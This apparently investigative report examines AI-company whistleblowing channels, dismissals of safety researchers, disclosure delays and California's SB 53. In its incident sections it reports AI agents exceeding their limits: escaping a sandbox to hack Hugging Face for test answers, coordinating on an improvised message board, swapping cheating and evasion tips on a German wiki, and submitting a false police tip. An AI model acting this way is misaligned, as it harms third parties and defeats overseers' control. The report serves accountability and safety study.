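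There is some evidence from other industries that internal reporting helps. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies that received more reports had fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer major lawsuits. The reports may have allowed managers to fix problems sooner, but well-run companies may also attract more reports and break fewer laws.

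Most whistleblowers report internally first. AIWI notes that about three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had done so, according to the commission's 2021 report. The figure covers only people who also went to a regulator, so it doesn't measure how often internal reports solve the problem.

The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, generally advises against reporting internally, particularly where company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must act in the company's interest. AIWI also cites research in which internal whistleblowers made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That share alone doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, because most whistleblowers start internally and would account for most retaliation cases even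 if going outside were equally risky.

The companies' reasons justify telling them early, but offer much weaker support for letting a company judge its own response without any outside check.

### Do staff know about the channels and use them?

None of the five companies publishes how many reports it receives, what it does about them or how often it finds retaliation. Anthropic has come closest. AIWI says that during a review of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, the company informally shared information about the use of its channel.

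This secrecy is unusual by corporate standards. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 companies in the Netherlands, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among the large companies that are more open about their channels.

Counts of reports would help, but a company that received three in a year might have few problems, or its staff might be afraid to report them. A confidential survey like the Pentagon's would help distinguish these cases by asking staff whether they had seen a safety incident in the past year and whether they had reported it. The institute suggests a simpler test, an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". It lists no such result for any of the companies it rates.

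AIWI has the only direct evidence about staff awareness, and it is limited. In interviews with current and former employees and contractors at frontier AI companies, the group found that many did not know about or understand their employer's channel. One person in its anonymous survey wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers would automatically learn if someone had taken training on internal whistleblowing, which could discourage people from finding out how the channel works.

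AIWI gives no sample size or percentages for this research, and people who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be more worried than their colleagues. The answers resemble those of service members who feared their peers, but we can't tell from them how common such fears are at AI companies.

The lack of figures also hides what happens after a report. After dismissals at OpenAI, Nolan pointed out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. They have the same control over information about their reporting channels. An engineer deciding whether to use one has no published record of whether the last report led to a change or whether the person who made it still works there.

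## What have AI developers done when safety incidents came to light inside the company?

No AI company publishes what became of the concerns its staff raised, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published dated accounts of several safety incidents in 2026. Outsiders can use them to work out how long each company took to notice a problem, tell the people affected and tell the public. In the best documented case, people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before its AI agents broke into another company's systems. (Agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction.)

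### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, agents running on these models escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find answers to the test. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents had been coordinating on a message board they improvised inside one of OpenAI's servers.

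The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No response described |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
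| July 5 | After the server failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's main systems | Did not know |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a security incident | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
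| July 19 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems | Began investigating |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |
| July 21 | The public learned of OpenAI's role | Announced it |

OpenAI describes the May sighting in one sentence and does not explain who was on the team, whether they told anyone or what happened next. The team may have made a report that nobody acted on, or thought the message board was just a curiosity. If they mentioned it only in an ordinary work discussion, as OpenAI prefers, an investigator might later find no record of it.

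The June alert reached people whose job was to act on it. Their decision is partly understandable, because the test asked agents to exploit weaknesses, so an agent probing a network could seem to be following instructions. But the responders had also found agents using a message board that nobody had given them, which was harder to explain as part of the test.

OpenAI did much more after the server failed in July. It blocked the weaknesses it had found and told the maker of the server software about the flaw within a day. But OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise that the message board existed or why it mattered. One of its teams had seen the board in May, and its responders had identified it in June, but this information had not reached the people who could have kept the tests switched off. Agents were back on the internet on July 8, a day after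 testing resumed.

Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI conceded more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI finally discovered the break-in at Hugging Face while investigating an alert about a different attack, which agents had made on OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The company told Hugging Face the day after it made the connection, and told the public a day later.

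In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, AIWI's founder Koch (2026) criticises OpenAI for going public only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Koch is right about the order of events, but if OpenAI's dates are correct, the company did not know that its agents were responsible until July 20. Its handling of the warnings in May and June deserves more criticism than how quickly it went public in July.

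### Who investigated OpenAI?

OpenAI ran its own investigation, with help from outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, reproduced by beSpacific (2026). OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

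The independent investigators published 91 pages, compared with OpenAI's 37. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) also says OpenAI "defined" those dates "as in-scope". About 1,200 agents used the message board during that week.

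All three early warnings came before July 7, and the investigators studied the agents' behaviour rather than the staff's. Their work was therefore unlikely to establish whom the May team told, or why on-call staff let the June test continue. OpenAI's account is the public's only source on both questions.

A LessWrong reader commenting on METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. METR had already called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,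 METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI later dismissed two employees who had worked on its investigation, one of whom was METR's technical contact. The reasons are in dispute, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

### What OpenAI changed

On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the unreleased model that had done most of the damage, and of models derived from it. It also delayed the release of its next major model, Astra, but unveiled it about a week after publishing the technical report.

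Before the incident, OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding. It has since extended this monitoring to training and testing. The company calculates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

That may be true, but the alert in June achieved little because the people who received it let the test go on. A new rule about what happens after an alert may therefore matter more. OpenAI now expects teams responding to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, whereas in June the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it.

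OpenAI has also promised a procedure for escalating misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions, whether an automated monitor or an employee notices it. This could help the next team that sees something like the message board. In August, OpenAI was still deciding which behaviour would trigger the procedure and who would have the authority to halt a test.

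### The German wiki and the government websites

OpenAI was slower to disclose another incident, which the public heard about from outsiders. Starting in May, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and used it to swap advice on cheating at tasks and evading restrictions. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) gives the following sequence:

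- **May:** the agents' activity begins.
- **June:** the site's moderator starts deleting their pages, and the agents make backups.
- **Some weeks before September 4:** OpenAI officials learn of the incident, according to two people familiar with the matter.
- **Late August:** Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, find the edits while searching the internet for rogue agents.
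- **September 4:** the researchers publish their findings.

The researchers linked the agents to OpenAI partly through the names the agents used. They also noticed that OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the episode. It is not clear whether OpenAI ever contacted the moderator, who had been cleaning up the pages since June.

Before publication, OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond properly to a report it had not seen. After publication, it said it was investigating, according to *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* (Bonifacic, 2026). It also argued that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that incident.

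This is a weak explanation. OpenAI's technical report includes other activity to give a fuller picture, even though OpenAI says that activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The report also discusses at length agents that began using an improvised message board in May, and the wiki had become such a board. If officials had known for weeks by September 4, they probably knew before the report came out on August 26.

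Four unnamed people told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to examine a broader pattern of such activity more closely, but had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and said it had acted in good faith, worked with outside experts and disclosed relevant incidents. It is not known whether the investigators used a formal channel or only argued their case in meetings.

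Koch and his co-authors link to *New York Times* articles from September 23 and 25 about further incidents, involving an Australian Medicare website and US government websites. They also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responding to criticism of the delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." In the same month, OpenAI did volunteer six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in its models, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

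### Anthropic searches its own records

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them mostly by searching about 141,000 transcripts of past hacking tests.

In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, attributes all four to tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

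Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its own mistake and for widening its search to about 481 million transcripts, where it found nothing else as serious. But the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic might have taken longer to find it if it had not been preparing to give outsiders access.

Anthropic also gave METR better terms than OpenAI had. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, whom Anthropic permitted to share confidential information. With this access, METR could ask whether anyone at Anthropic had noticed a problem earlier, a question Anthropic's own account leaves unanswered. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended.

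### The false police tip

On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. Claude filled in the form, claiming that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page had no description.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude not to submit anything destructive but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

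Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites a local television station. The company told the police on October 7 and published a report on October 9. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". If the September date is right, the tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic then left a false statement in a murder file for another nine days before telling the police. Most of the delay therefore came from poor monitoring rather than from reluctance to admit the mistake, but nine days was still a long time to wait.

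Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using a software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around restrictions on paid data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it has briefed the White House and notified each agency.

Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but withholding the names leaves Anthropic in control of what the public can check. The public knows how long the delay in Philadelphia was because the police talked about it, but outsiders cannot tell how long the other agencies waited.

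According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company had introduced a system in August that blocks a model's action and alerts a human when the model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets onto the internet. That system might well have missed the false tip, because Claude was supposed to be on the internet at the time. In October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch this kind of behaviour. This is a serious restriction for a company whose customers use its models on the web.

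### Where the time went

The table compares the four incidents whose dates are best known.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When those affected knew | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20, after warnings from about May 26 | Hugging Face announced it on July 16; OpenAI explained its role on July 20 | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 |
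| German wiki | From May | Some weeks before September 4 | Moderator deleting pages by June; no known notice from OpenAI | Outside researchers and Reuters on September 4 |
| Claude's January incident | January | August | By September 9 | Anthropic on September 9 |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | Anthropic and the police on October 9 |

In both of the Anthropic cases, most of the delay came before the company knew about the problem. Even an excellent reporting channel would have done little to shorten it, because staff hadn't yet noticed anything to report. These cases show a need for better monitoring. The military's problem is different, since the victim of an assault usually knows about it at once and has to decide whether to tell anyone.

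The OpenAI cases are closer to the military ones because people at OpenAI had relevant information before the company acted or disclosed the incidents. Little is known about what they did with that information. In their accounts, none of the companies mentions a report through a formal channel such as OpenAI's Integrity Line, but a company might leave one out to protect the person who made it.

Slow disclosure is institutional betrayal only if the people affected trusted or depended on the institution. The Philadelphia police and the wiki's moderator are not known to have trusted or depended on the companies. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so it was mostly OpenAI that depended on Hugging Face.

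OpenAI's own staff have a better claim to have been betrayed. The team that saw the message board in May, and the investigators who reportedly wanted a wider inquiry, relied on their employer to take their findings seriously. But we don't know what they reported or how managers responded, so it is too early to say that OpenAI betrayed them.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges that the company ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments properly and misled the public about its safety practices. The state also calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI has admitted that it could have responded earlier, which is not the same as admitting that the attack was foreseeable.

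The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The totals do not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were, and many may have been trivial. Bonta's office says it could not find out because OpenAI refused to give details. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the office said the company responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

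OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the case targeted something faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. But this is a better response to the claim that OpenAI's agents were unusually dangerous than to the claim that it hid what they did.

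The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation by each defendant, the return of any money wrongly obtained, and court orders to stop the alleged practices. The court has not ruled on these claims. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, California could demand the internal messages from May and June, which might show whether the team that saw the message board told anyone.

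## What has happened to AI company employees who raised safety concerns?

Outsiders do not know who was on the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May, or what happened to them. They know more about people who left AI companies and then talked about it. Most of the best-known cases come from OpenAI, perhaps partly because so many reporters cover it. Known cases also overrepresent conflict, because an employee whose manager fixed the problem has little reason to call a journalist.

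### The 2024 exit agreements

In 2024, OpenAI employees complained that the company had asked staff to sign agreements not to criticise it and had tied those agreements to their shares, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. If a researcher left with $2 million in shares she had already earned, one critical interview might have cost her several years' pay. Resigning normally frees people from an employer's power, but this threat could continue after they left.

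That June, 13 people who had worked at AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", though only seven gave their names. The signatories included staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They argued that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

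The letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, asked companies for four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- to create an anonymous channel reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let staff discuss risks openly, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to punish people who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

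In reply, OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both were inside the company, which was what the signers had objected to.

Outside pressure on OpenAI grew over the summer. In July, Whistleblower Network News described reports that anonymous whistleblowers had complained about the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A group of senators asked OpenAI about agreements that might have kept employees from warning regulators. The letter from Senator Schatz's office also asked whether OpenAI followed the whistleblowing rules it imposed on its suppliers.

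In August, CapEdge reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced the removal of the non-disparagement clauses and of the provisions that let the company cancel shares employees had already earned. Those provisions were a central issue in a letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan.

OpenAI had conceded the first of the four demands, but only after the agreements had publicly embarrassed it. The other demands also addressed subtler pressures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was considered fit to publish.

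### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak studied how well people can monitor models' written reasoning. Balesni tested models for behaviour that conflicts with their developers' intentions. Both had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had coined "pacing" to mean slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. A petition calling for pacing had been signed by 394 OpenAI employees.

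On October 9, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it had fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

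OpenAI was responding to an open letter to its safety oversight bodies that the three had published the day before. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the company's working norms and that their dismissal has made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Balesni wrote on social media that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

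OpenAI's public statements are very general, so most of the specific allegations come from news reports or from the three fired employees. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) describes the allegations about the employees' phones, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs. The table also uses NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini.

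| Issue | The allegation | The employees' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with METR, the outside investigator | Korbak says a manager told him OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing |
| Signal chats | OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research | They never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside |
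| Contact with other safety groups | Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke to them too much | He kept his managers informed, worked with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| An executive's email | Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed it | She had been given access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
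| A news article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model | Rumours reportedly named them as the source | They were not the source, and the article damaged their own work |
| A memo at board level | Rumours said they had shared it | Nobody at OpenAI ever raised this with them |

Greenblatt was an author of the outside investigators' report on Hugging Face, so conversations with him could have been part of Korbak's job, though they could also have gone beyond it. The messages might settle whether there was a leak, but if they have disappeared, neither OpenAI nor the three can use them as evidence.

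### Were the rules clear?

The two accounts may describe much of the same conduct. Balesni does not deny sharing material with outsiders, but says he had removed the sensitive parts and that senior people supported the work. OpenAI says the policies were clear, whereas Korbak and colleagues say the company was developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time".

OpenAI could support its side by publishing the rules that applied in August, with any secrets removed, but it has not done so. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three employees' recommendations, including one to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. It is odd to agree that these rules should be spelled out while dismissing people for breaking clear ones, though the policies the employees allegedly broke may have been different.

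OpenAI's accounts of METR's role are also hard to reconcile. Forlini reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct without linking the dismissals to METR. But NPR paraphrased OpenAI as saying that the mishandling of information "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that such work was part of the problem. The company also said that each of the three had violated policies more than once. If so, the case against Wang must involve more than her accident with the email.

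Even a real breach could be a pretext. Military investigators test for reprisal by asking whether the official would have taken the same action without the report. Applying that test to OpenAI would mean looking at how it treated a product manager or salesperson who used disappearing messages or opened the wrong email. If such employees kept their jobs, the three would have a much stronger claim of reprisal. That information is not public.

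So far, the employees have made more claims that can be checked than OpenAI has. IT records would show whether Wang asked to lose access to the inbox, and board members could confirm or deny that they knew about Balesni's work. OpenAI has published its conclusion but not the evidence for it. The company may have good legal reasons for withholding it, since employers who discuss former staff in detail risk lawsuits, but the public has no independent basis for believing its account.

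### Congress asks questions

In a letter on October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. According to Constantin, they sent OpenAI 11 groups of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They asked for answers by November 13, but the letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI could decline to answer.

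The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" dismissed for sharing information with an outside safety group. That description is hard to reconcile with the employees' own defence that they shared nothing confidential and stayed within their jobs. If that is true, they were doing authorised work, and the dismissal was unfair for a reason other than retaliation for whistleblowing. Their letter also does not identify a particular safety complaint for which OpenAI punished them.

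In a commentary, Koch and two co-authors argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. They note that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies committed to working with an independent evaluator. The timing is striking, but their argument depends on the alleged sharing being the kind OpenAI had promised. The three include people who run groups supporting whistleblowers, so they know the subject well but also have a stake in how the public sees this case.

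The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR. No lawsuit, settlement or independent review concerning the dismissals had been made public by early December 2026.

### A warning that reached executives

The House Democrats' letter also describes a less publicised case. Citing *The New York Times*, it says two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention the warnings.

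If this account is accurate, it is closer to institutional betrayal than anything yet established about the three dismissals. The two employees depended on executives to act, because nobody else could change how OpenAI tested its models. A better hotline would not have helped, because the warning had already reached people with the power to act on it.

The two employees who gave the warning had apparently wanted the wider monitoring that OpenAI introduced only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. There is no public account of how OpenAI treated the two afterwards.

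### Other dismissals and resignations

In 2024 OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner gives a different account. According to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, he had refused to sign an employees' letter demanding that the board resign, and had written a memo raising concerns about the company's security. Thezvi cautions that this is only one side of the story.

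*The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the planned release of erotic content on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. As in the October case, the company gives a reason unrelated to dissent, the former employee rejects it, and the evidence is not public. Several such disputes at one company are a reason for suspicion, but they do not show that any one of them involved retaliation, because people who argue with management can also break rules.

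Other employees left by choice. In the week of the *Journal*'s report, a researcher wrote in *The New York Times* that she had resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising. At Anthropic, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma published a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures that week from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, for different reasons.

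David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and called its culture "broken" in an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. According to 650 KENI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), Robinson argued that safety controls repeatedly fail across the industry and that AI companies should meet standards like those for nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. Such an essay might have put Robinson's shares at risk under the agreements that OpenAI withdrew in 2024, so withdrawing them probably made a practical difference.

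A researcher also resigned from Anthropic by September 2026 and issued dire warnings about AI. NPR reports that the Hugging Face break-in, at a rival company, contributed to the decision to resign. A video accompanying the CBS News report covers an Anthropic whistleblower, apparently the same person, who stood by a warning about AI in testimony. Neither account describes Anthropic punishing the researcher, and the resignation alone isn't evidence of retaliation.

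The best-known cases at Google and Meta are older and less directly about the dangers of advanced AI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* names Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whom Google dismissed, though Google called her departure a resignation, and Frances Haugen, who exposed internal documents from Meta, then called Facebook. It also describes a quieter response to critics, in which the company breaks up their team and announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. An ordinary ban on retaliation might not cover this, because no individual has lost a job for reporting, but everyone who worked there can see what happened to the team.

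### Concerns that companies acted on

The three dismissed researchers write that, until the week of their dismissal, OpenAI staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". This is better evidence than OpenAI's own praise for its culture, because people in a dispute with a former employer have little reason to flatter it. Balesni's account of working with board members on limits for models that are hard to monitor also suggests that some leaders took safety seriously.

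The pacing petition, which over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, is another sign that dissent was possible. By October, OpenAI had paused training on its most advanced models, and Altman was urging a slowdown. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, the model did not meet the company's safety standards. The petition may have contributed to these decisions, but so may the break-in, the attention from Congress and ordinary caution.

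We still can't tell from these examples how often an individual warning succeeds. An engineer might report a gap in a test and see it fixed within a week without anyone outside the company hearing of it. If 95 of 100 concerns ended that way and five led to public fights, newspapers would mostly cover those five fights.

Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases. Fearing the models is different from fearing managers, but employees' freedom to speak matters more as more of them become worried.

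### Why a justified dismissal can still silence people

Even if OpenAI was right that the three researchers gave model designs to an outsider, their colleagues can't see the evidence. They know only that three safety researchers talked to outside experts and that a security guard walked one of them out. An engineer who wants to ask METR about a strange test result may conclude that it is safer not to. Even a 5% chance of losing her job could stop her, because the harm would fall entirely on her while most of the benefit went to strangers.

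A vague explanation for a firing deters more conversations than a specific one. If OpenAI had told staff that the offence was describing an unreleased model's design in a private chat, they could avoid that and still talk to evaluators about everything else. Without such a rule, cautious people avoid the whole subject. The research leader's assurance that OpenAI does not "terminate employees for raising concerns" does little to help, because it leaves unclear which conversations are allowed.

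If OpenAI checked employees' personal phones, that may frighten people even more than the dismissals, because a phone may also hold messages to a lawyer, a journalist or a regulator. The second student at Notre Dame decided against a formal report because of what had happened to Lizzy Seeberg. An AI researcher who heard that colleagues' phones had been searched could similarly decide against raising a concern, without knowing whether the search was justified.

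So far, the evidence for this fear at OpenAI is mainly what the three say about their former colleagues. They are in a good position to know, but they also want the company to look bad for dismissing them. Confidential staff surveys before and after October would have been much better evidence.

OpenAI still has to protect its secrets. Rivals and foreign governments would like to have its model designs, and a detailed description of a security flaw could help an attacker. Free Press Journal also mentions the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November 2026 report by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

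Confidentiality also helps safety work. Researchers such as Korbak can find problems only if the company lets them see unreleased models and sensitive test results, and METR can investigate only if OpenAI trusts it with internal records. If leaks went unpunished, executives would probably share less with both. Disappearing messages are also a problem because a company under investigation by regulators may need to show who told what to whom.

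None of this requires OpenAI to withhold the reasons for a dismissal from the person it dismisses. If Korbak's account is right, he left without a written reason or an example of what he had done wrong, and giving him those would not have revealed any secret he didn't already know.

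## Can an AI company employee safely report outside the company?

How well the law protects someone who reports outside an AI company depends on their job, where they work, what they know and whom they tell. An engineer in California who tells the state's attorney general that her company broke its published safety rules has strong protection against punishment, while a contractor who tells a journalist about a danger that breaks no law has almost none. Most people with something to report are somewhere between the two.

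The United States has no single whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal protections for private-sector workers generally apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing, which seldom include AI safety concerns. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken the law, but company employees have no such general right. Most states protect only people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

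### Who does California protect?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or from using a contract or policy to prevent those disclosures. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but not someone who builds the billing system.

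Contractors do not qualify either. An analysis for the California Legislature lists their removal among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, industry groups including TechNet had opposed the bill unless it was amended, so legislators may have made these changes partly to get it passed.

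A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- **A breach:** the company has violated the part of SB 53 that sets out developers' safety duties.
- **A danger:** the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

The second ground is narrow. A catastrophic risk must be a foreseeable risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

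The first ground is broader than it looks, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for AI company staff, points out that this makes the commitments in a framework legally binding. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

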